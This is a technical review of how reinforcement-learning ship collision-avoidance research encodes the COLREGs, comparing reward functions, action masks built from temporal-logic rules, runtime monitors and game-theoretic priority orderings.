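A reward function is the last place where people can read a designer's interpretation of the COLREGs, because after training only the network's learned parameters steer the ship. Most reward functions for ships add up several terms, such as one for staying on the route and one for keeping away from traffic, and designers express the rules through the sizes of those terms. Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020), in *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the formulas and almost all the numbers for one such function, so a reader can calculate which behaviour earns the most reward.

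### One reward, term by term

In Meyer and colleagues' work, the own ship is a simulated copy of CyberShip II, a model supply ship 1.255 m long with a top speed of 2 m/s. It has 180 range sensors, spaced two degrees apart, which reach 1.5 km. They trained it with PPO among round islands and target ships that moved in straight lines.

Meyer and colleagues score every step of an episode. The simplest reward would score each episode once, at the end, as a success or a failure, but episodes are long, and a single score would give almost no information about which actions had helped.

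The first term rewards progress along the route. Let a be the ship's speed as a fraction of its top speed, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between its heading and a point further along the route. At full speed in the right direction, a is 1. Let b be the ship's closeness to the route, which is 1 on the line and shrinks towards 0 with distance. Then

path reward = (a + c)(b + c) − c²

where c is a constant. If the reward depended on b alone, the ship would learn to reach the route and stop there. Multiplying by a removes that incentive, but a stationary ship would then score zero however far it was from the route, so the learner would get no hint that being closer is better. Adding c restores the hint.

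The second term penalises closeness to land, mostly to land ahead. The third deals with other ships, and it is where the COLREGs come in. For a single target, the penalty is

P = 75 / (1 + e^|θ|) × e^((p·v − q)·x)

Here θ is the target's bearing from the own ship's bow in radians, x is its distance in metres, and v is the component of the target's velocity towards the own ship. Both p and q depend on whether the target is to starboard, to port or astern, and p also depends on whether it is approaching or moving away. The side sectors end at 112.5 degrees from the bow, the boundary for overtaking in Rule 13. Meyer and colleagues reason that targets to starboard should get more weight because the COLREGs favour passing port side to port side.

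The program averages this penalty over all the sensors, giving more weight to those that point ahead. At a distance of 500 m, neighbouring beams are about 17 m apart, so a large ship seen from the side interrupts several beams and adds more to the penalty than a small boat in the same place.

A weight λ, between 0 and 1, balances the route against the traffic. The program multiplies the path reward by λ and each target's penalty by 1 − λ. With the printed settings, λ is about 0.08 for an approaching target at 500 m and about 0.62 for one moving away at the same distance. The route therefore hardly counts while a ship is approaching, but it matters again soon after the ship has passed. The program also applies a living penalty, a small fixed amount subtracted at every step, to encourage the ship to finish. A collision scores −10,000.

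This function omits the stand-on duty. Meyer and colleagues assume that the own ship must give way to everyone, because it is much smaller than the ships it meets and Rule 18 protects vessels restricted in their ability to manoeuvre. But Rule 18 does not give one power-driven ship priority over another just because it is larger. The assumption simplifies training, since the own ship never has to hold its course and wait, but at sea it could lead the own ship to manoeuvre just as a ship on its port side was giving way.

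### The same target on either bow

Suppose the own ship and a target are both moving at 1.41 metres per second, on courses at right angles that will bring them together. The target is 500 m away, 45 degrees off the own ship's starboard bow, and the part of its velocity that points towards the own ship is 1 metre per second. For an approaching target to starboard, the preprint's table of settings gives p = 0.004 and q = 0.007. The exponent is (0.004 − 0.007) × 500 = −1.5, and

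P = 75 × 0.313 × e^(−1.5) ≈ 5.2

If the target is instead 45 degrees to port, p is 0.007 and q is 0.009. The exponent is then −1.0 and the penalty is about 8.6. The penalty is larger for the ship to port, which would ordinarily have to give way, than for the ship to starboard, to which the own ship must give way under Rule 15.

The next table repeats the calculation for other speeds and distances, leaving out the factor 1 − λ and the averaging over sensors.

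| Target's speed towards the own ship | Side | Penalty at 250 m | Penalty at 500 m | Penalty at 1,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | Starboard | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 m/s | Port | 5.9 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 m/s | Starboard | 11.1 | 5.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 m/s | Port | 14.2 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| 2 m/s | Starboard | 30.2 | 38.7 | 63.8 |
| 2 m/s | Port | 82.0 | 286 | 3,486 |

At low speeds the starboard target brings a larger penalty, as the designers intended. The two penalties are equal at about 0.67 metres per second, and above that the port target's is larger. This happens because the designers gave speed less weight on the starboard side, which already carried a heavy penalty, to stop the ship reacting too strongly.

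The bottom two rows are stranger because the penalty rises with distance. The exponent turns positive once v exceeds 1.75 metres per second to starboard or 1.29 to port. Including the factor 1 − λ raises these limits only slightly, to about 1.8 and 1.3 at 500 m. Above these limits, a distant ship incurs a larger penalty than a near one, so the own ship would score better by letting it come closer. Most merchant ships go much faster than two metres per second, which is less than four knots. The paper's table of vessel settings lists no speeds for the targets used in training. Since the trained policy kept clear of other ships, either those targets were slow or the program differed from the printed formula.

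### What the policy learned

In simple tests with two ships, the policy behaved much as the rules require. It reliably turned to starboard in head-on encounters, even when the target's angle of approach varied by up to five degrees either way. In crossings it usually passed behind the target, but it crossed ahead, with a good margin, when the target approached from more than 45 degrees off the bow. Meyer and colleagues defend this as an efficient way to keep "well clear", but they do not show that circumstances prevented the policy from passing behind, the preferred action under Rule 15.

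So the policy turned to starboard in head-on encounters even though, for all but slow targets, the formula penalises a ship on the port side more. This can happen because learning maximises the total reward over an episode, which also depends on the route, the weight λ, how long the target stays in each sector and what traffic the ship met in training. Anyone who wants to know which way the ship will turn therefore has to run the simulator rather than compare p and q for the two sides.

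Meyer and colleagues also tested the policy in a digital copy of the Trondheim Fjord in Norway, with traffic reconstructed from AIS records. It steered well between the small islands of Froan when there was no traffic, but when it met a ship in a narrow passage there, it tended to get lost looking for another way to its destination. The islands in training were round and the ship could always go around them, so the policy had never practised waiting for a channel to clear. As evidence that the policy followed the rules in this traffic, the researchers present example tracks they chose, but they don't report how often it did so.

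### A collision risk index

Heiberg, Larsen and Meyer (2022) kept the terms for the route and for land, but replaced the penalty for other ships with a collision risk index. They had introduced the design in a preprint, *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021). The index gives each target a number from 0 to 1, and the program subtracts ten times that number from the reward at every step. The formula is

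risk = max(0, 0.3 √(u_D · u_T) + 0.2 u_B + 0.3 u_R + 0.2 u_V)

The first four inputs are fuzzy membership functions, the graded measures of danger described in the previous section. They work as follows:

- u_D depends on DCPA. It is 1 up to 320 m and falls to 0 at 1,500 m.
- u_T depends on TCPA. It is 1 when the closest approach is near and falls to 0 when it is far off.
- u_B depends on bearing. It is 1 from 22.5 degrees to port to 45 degrees to starboard, then falls to 0 at the port beam but not until dead astern on the starboard side.
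- u_R depends on distance. It is 1 within eight ship lengths and 0 beyond 18.
- u_V is the target's speed towards the own ship divided by its total speed, so it is 1 for a target heading straight at the own ship and −1 for one heading straight away.

The formula multiplies u_D by u_T before taking the square root, so this part of the risk is high only when both are high. A ship that will pass very close in an hour, or far away in one minute, adds little.

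In the 500 m crossing, DCPA is zero and TCPA is 250 seconds. The first part of the index contributes 0.25 and the velocity part 0.14. The distance part contributes nothing for an own ship shorter than about 28 m. Bearing adds 0.20 when the target is to starboard and 0.09 when it is to port. The penalty is therefore about 6.0 for a starboard target and 4.8 for a port target, the reverse of the earlier result. The reason is easy to see because the bearing term is larger to starboard and its weight is printed.

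The index also removes the odd behaviour at higher speeds, because no term grows with distance, but it does so by leaving out the ships' absolute speed. Heiberg and colleagues divide the limits for TCPA by the relative speed of the two ships, and that speed then cancels out of u_T. They chose a ratio for the velocity part so that differences in speed would not distort the index. If both ships went ten times as fast on the same courses, the index would stay the same, even though the own ship would have 25 seconds to act instead of 250. They acknowledge that faster ships pose a higher risk but leave this outside the scope of their work.

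The researchers added or changed several parts of the formula because earlier versions produced the wrong behaviour. The first version had no velocity part, and the own ship crossed ahead of targets, so they added one. They took the outer distance limit from an older model of the space navigators keep around a ship, which is larger on the starboard side. This made the penalty for approaching from other directions too small, so they made the limit the same in all directions. They started with weights from the literature that favoured DCPA and TCPA, then shifted some of the weight to the other inputs until the ship behaved as they wanted.

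After about 4,000 training episodes, collisions had fallen almost to zero. The policy then behaved correctly in all 100 test episodes, which covered head-on encounters and crossings from each side, with small variations in the angles. But a policy with a true failure rate of 1% would still be quite likely to pass 100 tests in a row, and each test was an isolated encounter with one other ship. Heiberg and colleagues also ran the policy in the Trondheim Fjord traffic, where it navigated successfully, but they did not assess whether it followed the rules there. The index is easier to read than the 2020 reward, but they did not test the two against each other, and nobody has shown that the index produces better conduct.

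### A fixed penalty for breaking a rule

*COLREGs-compliant ship collision avoidance strategy based on proximal policy optimization algorithm* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach, in which the reward at each step is the sum of terms for time, DCPA, distance from the planned route, distance from the destination, collisions and the COLREGs. The researchers scale the everyday terms to lie between −1 and 1. Critical events bring rewards or penalties of up to 1,000, and the COLREGs term is −500.

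According to the description, the program applies this penalty when the ship breaks a rule such as those in Rules 13 to 16. The printed formula gives −500 "if satisfies COLREGs", which would penalise obedience and is presumably a misprint. It is harder to explain why the term described as a reward for keeping a safe distance gives +1 whenever DCPA is above zero and −1 otherwise. Zhao and colleagues calculate DCPA with a sign that depends on which side the target will pass. Taken literally, the formula rewards passing on one side regardless of distance, so a miss of one metre on that side scores the same as a miss of one mile.

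A fixed penalty is easy to understand, but the program must first classify the encounter to decide whether the ship has broken a rule. Zhao and colleagues describe classifying encounters by the target's bearing alone. Any target within 15 degrees of the bow counts as head-on, which would include a slow ship that the own ship is overtaking from directly behind. Crossings from port and starboard share one label, although the own ship's duties are opposite in each.

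In Zhao and colleagues' main crossing test, the own ship starts at (1000, 1000) and heads towards the upper right of the chart, while the target starts at (1000, 4000) and heads towards the lower right. The target is on the own ship's port side, so the own ship is the stand-on vessel. It nevertheless turned to starboard early, and Zhao and colleagues present the turn as compliance with Rule 15. Rule 17 allows a stand-on ship to act once the other is clearly failing to give way, but they do not argue that this had happened. They summarise Rule 17 in their introduction to the COLREGs but do not mention it when describing the reward.

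Zhao and colleagues did not compare their policy with any other. They argue that PPO without a model of risk tends to produce unsafe tracks, which would make the comparison misleading. A more useful test would be to remove only the −500 COLREGs term and train again, which they list as future work. Without this test, nobody can tell whether the term affected the ship's behaviour at all.

| Reward | How the rules enter | Rules it addresses | Nearby rules without a term | Evidence of compliance |
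|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | Penalty by sector, distance and target's speed | 14, 15, 16, and 18 by assumption | 13, 17 | Two-ship tests and chosen tracks |
| Heiberg and colleagues | Weighted risk index | 14, 15, 16 | 13, 17, 18 | 100 two-ship episodes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Fixed penalty for a breach | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 17, 18 | One crossing, one head-on encounter |

All three omit safe speed, restricted visibility and the general duty of good seamanship. The path reward that the first two share works against Rule 6, because it is highest at full speed whatever the conditions. None has a term for Rule 8's requirement that a turn be large enough for the other crew to notice. Zhao and colleagues even say that their reward discourages excessive manoeuvring, and they praise the smoothness of the tracks. Heiberg and colleagues acknowledge that they set many rules aside as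 ambiguous, and say that no ship can claim full compliance until someone has defined the required behaviour unambiguously.

### High scores for bad behaviour

A learner maximises the reward formula, which can give a high score to behaviour its designer never wanted. Meyer and colleagues name standing still and going in circles as typical examples. Their path reward, which multiplies out to ab + c(a + b), shows how both can arise. A ship stopped on the route makes no progress (a = 0) but is as close to the route as possible (b = 1), so it still earns c at every step. A ship circling close to the route earns about the same on average, because its forward and backward progress along the route cancel out.

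Moving forward earns more per step than stopping, but reaching the destination ends the episode and all further reward. A ship that has nearly arrived can therefore do better by stopping just short and collecting c indefinitely. The living penalty prevents this only if it is larger than c.

Penalties that are too large cause the opposite problem. The road-driving simulator highway-env does not allow negative rewards, because a car that expects only losses may learn to crash early and end the episode. Meyer and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.999, so losing 10 points at every step forever adds up to 10 / (1 − 0.999) = 10,000, the same as the collision penalty. A ship that expected to lose more than 10 points per step indefinitely would score better by colliding at once. Most encounters are too short for losses to reach 10,000, which is a good reason to make the collision penalty that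 large.

Zhao and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95. If the −500 penalty applies at each step of a breach, as their formula for the total implies, a ship in breach for three steps loses 500 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.9025), or about 1,426 points. That is more than it would lose in a collision if the collision penalty is 1,000, the top of their scale. The same discount factor reduces that 1,000 to about 6 points when the collision is 100 steps ahead, which gives the ship little reason to act early if the steps are short.

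Over-caution can also raise the score. Meyer and colleagues' reward gives the route only 8% of its usual weight while a ship is approaching at 500 m, so a very wide detour lowers the score very little. The bearing part of the risk index does not depend on distance, so a target 45 degrees off the starboard bow adds 2 points per step to the penalty whether it is 1,400 m or 100 m away. The own ship can avoid some of that penalty by turning to change the target's bearing, even if the two ships would have passed safely.

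The usual remedy is to adjust a weight and train again, but the terms interfere with one another. Meyer and colleagues found that a formula with fewer numbers was harder to tune, because when different encounters shared the same numbers, a change that improved one made another worse. They ended up with separate settings for each side and each direction of travel, about twenty numbers in all, which they chose by intuition and by watching the ship. Heiberg and colleagues tried a smoother curve for DCPA and rejected it because its high values outweighed the other parts of the index.

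### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

One kind of added reward is immune to these problems. Let Φ(s) be a number that the designer assigns to each situation s, such as a higher number for being closer to the destination. When the ship moves from situation s to s′, the program adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode these additions form the sum

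γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every Φ except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the designer sets Φ to zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting situation, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this in 1999, and the method is called potential-based shaping. With this method, a ship that sails in a circle loses on the second half whatever shaping reward it gained on the first.

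Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which policy is best when episodes can differ in length. The living penalty is such a constant. It lowers a slow ship's total reward more than a fast one's, and Meyer and colleagues added it to change which policy is best.

Potential-based shaping can speed up learning, for example by hinting at the direction of the destination, but it cannot teach the COLREGs to a ship whose other rewards favour breaking them. In the crossing from the first section, turning 60 degrees to port gave a larger DCPA than turning 30 degrees to starboard. If the reward depends on DCPA and the port turn scores best, it will still score best after any amount of potential-based shaping. A COLREGs term has to change the best policy, so the theorem's guarantee cannot apply to it.

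The size of the penalty therefore affects whether the ship follows the rule. Suppose that, without any COLREGs term, the port turn returns 100 points and the starboard turn 90. With a penalty of 5 for crossing ahead, the port turn still returns more, at 95. A penalty of 15 makes the starboard turn better, but it is too small in an encounter where the port turn is worth 30 points more. The ship will cross ahead whenever the advantage exceeds the penalty. Rule 15 also allows for circumstances, but a court would consider what those circumstances were rather than how much time the ship saved.

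### Why researchers still use rewards

The same penalties are also the main argument for rewards. The COLREGs sometimes conflict, and a ship in crowded water may have no option that satisfies its duties to every other vessel. A reward function can still rank the available options. The velocity-obstacle planner described earlier stops the ship when it finds no permitted velocity, which may be a poor choice with another vessel close behind. A reward-trained policy can pass closer to one ship to avoid hitting another. If the penalty for a collision is far larger than the penalty for any breach, the policy can also depart from a rule to escape immediate danger, as Rule 2(b) requires, without anyone programming that exception.

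A reward can also penalize violations by degree. Because the risk index grades DCPA, a policy that falls slightly short of a safe distance loses only a little reward. The learner therefore gets useful feedback long before it can satisfy the rule.

Heiberg and colleagues say their index is an effective way to guide a learner towards the COLREGs and takes few resources. The claim about resources is fair, because changing the reward requires no new algorithm and no mathematical model of the ship beyond the simulator. But they also point out that neural networks like theirs offer few guarantees of safety or predictability.

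Part of the difficulty is that PPO maximises average return. If a policy collides in one episode out of 10,000, a penalty of 10,000 lowers that average by at most one point, and slightly faster passages in the other episodes can make up for it. Some recent designs change what the learner maximises instead of adding more reward terms. In a 2025 method by Jia, Gao and He, described by Zhao and colleagues, the ship practises high-risk encounters more often and learns from measures such as conditional value at risk, the average result over the worst fraction of cases. This gives rare disasters more weight. The method does not define what counts as a breach, so a designer still has to write the COLREGs terms and choose their sizes.

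A finite penalty, however large, leaves the forbidden action available, and reward-trained controllers do break the rules in tests that count violations. To rule out a particular turn, a designer has to remove it from the available actions before the policy chooses.

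## Enforcing the rules as hard constraints

Action masking removes forbidden actions from a policy's options before it chooses one. The network still gives every action a probability, but a separate, fixed program sets the probability of each forbidden action to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to one. The policy therefore cannot break a rule to earn more reward. The mask also applies during training, so even an untrained policy's random steering stays within the mask's limits.

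A mask need not contain any traffic rules. *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy with PPO to choose among 18 heading changes, spread evenly around the circle. Its mask uses velocity obstacles to remove headings that would lead to a collision. After training only in simulation, the policy steered a 17-ton unmanned vessel through congested waters, so masked policies can work on real craft. But this mask would allow the 60-degree turn to port in the crossing from the first section, because that turn avoids a collision.

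Krasowski and Althoff built their mask from the COLREGs, so they needed a version of each rule that a computer could check against the predicted tracks of two ships.

### A crossing rule in symbols

With their settings filled in and the names slightly shortened, the rule for a ship that must give way in a crossing is

G ( persistent crossing ⇒ ( F[0, 130] starboard turn ∧ F[60, 200] ¬ collision possible ) )

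The symbols have fixed meanings:

- G means "at every time step from now on".
- ⇒ means "if the part before this is true, the part after it must be true".
- F means "at some time", and the brackets after it give the earliest and latest time in seconds.
- ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".

The formula applies whenever a lasting crossing begins in which the own ship must give way. It requires the own ship to turn to starboard within 130 seconds, and the two ships to be off a collision course at some time between 60 and 200 seconds after the crossing begins.

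A ship that never meets another vessel also satisfies this formula. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) call this vacuous satisfaction in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, which reuses the give-way rules to search for a controller's failures. A high compliance rate therefore means little unless the ship had encounters.

In the formula, a crossing exists when the target lies between 5 and 112.5 degrees off the own ship's starboard bow, is heading towards the own ship's left, and a collision is possible. A collision is possible if, on their present courses, the ships would pass within three target lengths of each other and are closing fast enough to cover the distance between them in 420 seconds. A crossing is "persistent" if it does not exist now but will exist at every step from 10 to 60 seconds ahead if neither ship manoeuvres. A starboard turn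 counts once the ship's heading has changed by at least 20 degrees.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), which writes German road rules in a similar logic, calls these two layers codification and concretisation. Codification turns the sentence into logical symbols, and concretisation fixes what each phrase in it means. Two maritime lawyers could accept the codification above and still disagree about every number in it.

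The formula's numbers also combine to set requirements that none of them sets alone. The formula has no term for "early", for example, but if the crossing begins 420 seconds before the ships would meet and the turn may take up to 130 seconds, the ship must finish turning by about 290 seconds before they would meet. That is a little under five minutes, whereas Salter's master mariner wanted 12.

The formula for head-on encounters is the same except for its trigger. In overtaking, the turn may be to either side. The stand-on rule uses another operator, U, for "until". Whenever the own ship is the stand-on vessel, it does not turn until it stops being the stand-on vessel. The emergency rule has the same form. Once an emergency begins, the ship carries out an emergency manoeuvre until the emergency is over.

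### From formulas to permitted actions

A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. In Krasowski and Althoff's rulebook, the emergency rule comes first, followed by the three give-way rules, which rank equally, and then the stand-on rule. So if the target changes course in a way that requires the own ship to give way, the duty to give way replaces the duty to hold course.

A statechart implements this order. It is a diagram of the situations the ship can be in and the conditions for moving between them. It has six states: no encounter, standing on, giving way in a crossing, giving way head-on, overtaking and emergency. Since at most one encounter label can apply to a pair of ships, the chart is never in two states at once. Each state has its own list of permitted actions. With no encounter, the policy can choose any ordinary combination of turning rate and acceleration. It has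 only one permitted action when the ship must stand on, and only one in an emergency, which is to hand over to a separate controller that does not learn.

The test for an emergency is more cautious than the test for a crossing because it covers everywhere the target could go if it turned or changed speed as hard as the model allows, rather than only where it would go if it carried on as it was. With the printed limits, the target could end up some 700 m from its expected position after three minutes. The emergency rule takes over if the own ship's present course would take it into any place the target could reach by then. The controller then normally steers for a point behind the target's stern. If the target is coming almost straight at the own ship, steering for the stern would bring the ships closer to a head-on collision, so the controller turns the own ship 90 degrees instead. If the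 target is coming up from almost directly behind, a short burst of speed may be enough.

When the own ship must give way, a search program determines which actions to allow. It starts with turns in the required direction that change the heading by at least 20 degrees in 40 seconds. For each turn, it predicts both ships' tracks, assuming the target holds its course and speed. The turn passes if the ships keep clear throughout and are no longer on a collision course at the end. If the turn fails, the program extends it in 40-second steps, adding either more turning or a steady course at the same or a higher speed, up to a total of 200 seconds. The policy may choose only a first move that begins a manoeuvre that passed, and must then keep to one of the approved manoeuvres until the risk is gone.

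### One crossing under the mask

In the crossing from the first section, the ships would pass 354 m apart. If the target is 300 m long, that is less than three target lengths (900 m). At the moment described there, with 406 seconds to go, the ships have been within the 420-second limit for about 13 seconds, so the statechart has just entered its crossing state.

Until then, the policy could take any action. Now it cannot turn to port or hold its course. Only two turning rates in the action set are fast enough to change the heading by 20 degrees in 40 seconds. The slower one turns the ship by 27.5 degrees and raises the DCPA to about 1,380 m. The faster one turns it by 41 degrees and raises the DCPA to about 1,860 m. Both DCPAs exceed 900 m after a single segment, so both turns are allowed, and the policy chooses between them based on what it has learned about reward.

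Forty seconds later, no collision is possible under the definition. The statechart returns to "no encounter" and the policy has its full set of actions back, although the target is still about 4 km away. If the ship immediately turned back to its old course, the DCPA would fall to about 480 m, and the statechart would enter a new crossing encounter and force another turn to starboard. To reach its destination efficiently, the ship has to hold the new course for a while. The mask does not enforce this, so the policy has to learn this part of seamanship from the reward.

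### What the mask cost

Dangerous encounters are rare in recorded traffic, so Krasowski and Althoff constructed 2,000 of them, using 70% for training and the rest for testing. In each, the ships start 2,000 to 3,500 m from where they would come closest, at 3 to 7 metres per second, and the target ship holds a nearly steady course. The own ship is a 175 m container ship. They trained three types of policy with PPO. The first had no COLREGs term in its reward, the second had one, and the third had both the term and the mask. They trained each type with ten random seeds, for three million steps per seed.

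For a second test, the researchers searched AIS data for January 2019 from three areas of open sea off the US coast. The data, about 30 gigabytes, contained 49 critical encounters, in which the ships crossed paths and came within 5 km of each other. The researchers replaced one ship in each encounter with their own. They also tested the two unmasked types with the mask switched on after training.

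| Policy | Constructed: reached goal | Constructed: collided | Constructed: violations per run | Recorded: reached goal | Recorded: collided | Recorded: violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No COLREGs term | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 83.1% | 0.41% | 0.75 |
| COLREGs term | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| No COLREGs term, mask added later | 44.0% | 0% | 0 | 78.3% | 0% | 0 |
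| COLREGs term, mask added later | 47.6% | 0% | 0 | 82.4% | 0% | 0 |
| COLREGs term, trained with mask | 86.3% | 0% | 0 | 78.2% | 0% | 0 |

Training with the mask lowered the success rate on the constructed encounters by about four percentage points and lengthened the average run from 544 to 647 seconds. Those losses are worth accepting on a ship, because none of the ten policies trained with the mask collided in any of its 600 encounters.

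The zero for violations is weaker evidence, because Krasowski and Althoff counted violations with the same formulas they used to build the mask. Any other result would have meant a programming error. The counts for the unmasked policies also need careful interpretation, because a give-way ship that fails to manoeuvre adds one violation per encounter, while a stand-on ship adds one for every ten-second step in which it breaks its duty. A rate of 2.24 per run could therefore come from a few long breaches.

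The reward in the comparison also has a problem. Krasowski and Althoff took its COLREGs term from Meyer and colleagues and say that they kept the same values. With the values in the preprint, that penalty grows with distance for all but slow targets, and the ships in this test were not slow. Unless the program differed from the printed formula, the reward-trained policy was learning from a badly scaled version of the rules. That might explain why it did only slightly better than the policy with no COLREGs term. The experiment shows that the mask beats this reward, but it doesn't show how well a better reward would do.

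Switching on the mask after training cut the success rate from 90.7% to 47.6%. Krasowski and Althoff say the likely reason is that the mask takes the ship to places the policy rarely visited in training. A policy trained without the mask can cut across a target's bow, and it learns to reach its goal from there. When the mask forces a long turn to starboard instead, the ship ends up off its usual track with less time left, and the policy has had little training in getting back. Ships with the mask added after training also spent about 10% of their steps under the emergency controller, compared with 6% for the policy trained with the mask.

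On recorded traffic, the same change reduced performance by only about two points. Those encounters were milder, as the unmasked policies' lower collision rates also suggest, and the emergency controller was active in only about 2% of steps. The mask seldom pushed the ship into unfamiliar situations. The three masked types did not differ significantly in how often they reached their goals there, and 49 encounters are too few to tell whether training with the mask helps in ordinary traffic.

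Masks can also make learning easier. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a toolkit that builds masks, which it calls shields, for small grid-world games. In a game with a pursuer, the learner without a shield never found a good way to avoid capture, while the shielded one could use its training to learn the task. The effect of a mask probably depends on which choices it leaves open. A ship under a give-way duty loses nearly all its choices for at least 40 seconds, often in the part of the voyage that determines whether it arrives on time.

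### What the proof covers

Krasowski and Althoff prove that the statechart follows the rulebook and that every action the mask permits complies with it. They could not specify the emergency duty formally, so they do not prove that the ship will never collide, though they observed no collisions in simulation.

The proof also assumes that exactly two ships, both power-driven, are on the open sea with no obstacles or traffic lanes, and that the voyage begins outside any encounter. The own ship must move exactly as its model predicts and observe the target without error. The requirement to keep a safe speed is represented only as a fixed speed cap.

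Even within these limits, the formalisation sometimes differs from the treaty. Rule 8 allows a ship to avoid a collision by changing speed, but only a turn satisfies the formula. If the own ship in the crossing could halve its speed at once, the DCPA would rise to about 1,790 m, more than the gentler of the two permitted turns achieves. A court might well approve this manoeuvre, but it would violate the formula and the mask would block it.

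The statechart's overtaking rule is looser than the treaty's, because it ends the overtaking ship's duty as soon as no collision is possible, even if the ship is not yet past and clear. Suppose the own ship draws level with a slower vessel to port, at a safe distance, and then turns left across its path. The printed definitions treat this as a new crossing in which the own ship is the stand-on vessel, but the treaty would still require it to keep clear. The mask could therefore permit conduct that breaks Rule 13, and the proof would still hold, because it only shows compliance with the formulas.

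The proof also does not show that the mask always leaves the ship an allowed action. The search can find none if no turn resolves the encounter within 200 seconds. Krasowski and Althoff acknowledge that they had to tune the parameters by hand to keep the rules satisfiable, and they leave proving satisfiability to later work. An emergency could also begin while the ship is still giving way. In the example, the formula allows the ship to finish its turn as late as 290 seconds before the ships would meet. A ship that had not turned by then would enter the emergency state less than a minute later, with roughly four minutes left.

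They reply to such doubts that the parameters are explicit, so people can inspect them and readjust them when regulations change. They contrast this with planners and rewards in which it is often hard to see how the COLREGs have been interpreted. This is a good reply, because a regulator who thinks 20 degrees is too small for a clear turn can find that number in a table. Readers can also find mistakes. For example, according to the text, an emergency ends only when the ships are more than a set distance apart, but the inequality in the printed formula is reversed.

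The numbers are open to inspection, but they have to be changed together, and the policy may need retraining afterwards. Suppose the regulator asked for turns of 45 degrees. The fastest ordinary turning rate changes the heading by only 41 degrees in 40 seconds, so no turn would qualify, and the search would return nothing until someone also changed the segment length or the turning rates. The policy would then be using a mask it had not trained with, and the constructed tests show how much worse a policy can perform when that happens.

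### Monitoring when the prediction is uncertain

Wind, waves and imperfect sensors make a target's present and future positions uncertain. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with runtime monitoring, in which a program continually checks a formula while the ship is under way. The paper's monitor checks whether a crossing or head-on encounter is about to persist and, if so, starts an evasive turn.

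The method uses robustness, a number that is positive when a formula holds and negative when it does not, and whose size shows by how much it holds or fails. A single predicted track for the target gives a single robustness value. Dietrich and colleagues instead predict a region that should contain the target at each future moment, and calculate the lowest and highest robustness possible within it. An interval from −1.0 to 2.4, for example, means there may or may not be an encounter. The ship turns as soon as the upper end becomes positive, which is close to what Rule 7 requires of a mariner in doubt.

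To find the size of these regions, the researchers made about 100 runs with a physical model ship and measured how far waves and other disturbances pushed it off its calculated motion. They fed disturbances of that size into a simulator, built each region from 1,500 simulated tracks and checked it against 1,500 more. This gives a statistical guarantee that, with very high confidence, the predicted regions contain at least about 95% of possible tracks. The guarantee holds only if the disturbances at sea resemble the measured ones. In two of 60 later trials with waves, the disturbances fell outside the measured range.

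The test took place in a wave basin, with a one-metre model tugboat as the own ship and a 2.6 m model drillship as the target. The new monitor detected all 40 encounters that arose, and the tugboat never collided. With a monitor that used the same kind of logic but only the centre of each region, the tugboat collided in three of eight head-on encounters in waves. With one based on TCPA, it collided once in ten such encounters. The TCPA monitor often warned earlier than the new monitor, but it sometimes turned the ship too soon and sometimes too late. These are small numbers, and the encounters differed between monitors because the ships' starting directions varied.

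This method has run on physical model vessels and involves no reinforcement learning. A conventional controller steered the tugboat, and its evasive manoeuvre was a fixed turn of about 46 degrees to starboard. A motion-capture system measured both ships' positions very accurately, so the experiment tested uncertainty about the target's future path but very little uncertainty about its current position. The monitor decides when a ship must act but doesn't check whether the action complies with the rules. It could still replace the part of a mask that assumes a single future for the target. The researchers' head-on sector extends 10 degrees to each side of the bow, twice the figure Krasowski used in 2024, an example of an explicit parameter changing in practice.

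### Leaving some priorities open

When a third ship is present, the own ship may have to hold its course for one vessel and turn for another. Krasowski and Althoff leave out such encounters because the COLREGs do not specify which duty takes priority. A designer who adds penalties together still sets a priority through the choice of weights. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines*, try to enforce only the priorities that the law contains.

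They use a partial order, a ranking that can leave some items unranked against each other. They read Rule 2(b) as putting collision avoidance above both giving way and standing on, and they don't rank those two duties against each other. One manoeuvre is better than another if, for everything it does worse, it does something more important better. If two manoeuvres both avoid a collision, but one breaks only the give-way duty and the other breaks only the stand-on duty, neither is better. A manoeuvre that keeps both duties but ends in a collision is worse than either of them.

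Lercher and colleagues then model the encounter as a "posetal" game, named after "partially ordered set". Each ship chooses a complete track in advance from a finite list. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no ship could do better by its own priorities by changing only its own track. In an encounter of three ships arranged in a triangle, the legal priorities alone allowed 102 equilibria. Giving each ship a preference for a short, fast passage, ranked below every legal duty, reduced these to 17. The number fell to 11 when one ship also ranked giving way above standing on, and to 6 when another ship then did the opposite.

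The researchers prove that extra priorities can remove equilibria but never add one. An owner can therefore adjust a ship's preferences without making any new conduct acceptable. With weighted rewards, by contrast, changing one weight can produce behaviour that nobody had approved. A regulator can also refine the law by adding priorities. When the researchers added Rule 18's order of vessel types to a triangle that included a fishing vessel, the number of legal equilibria fell from 92 to 50. In all 42 that disappeared, a power-driven ship failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

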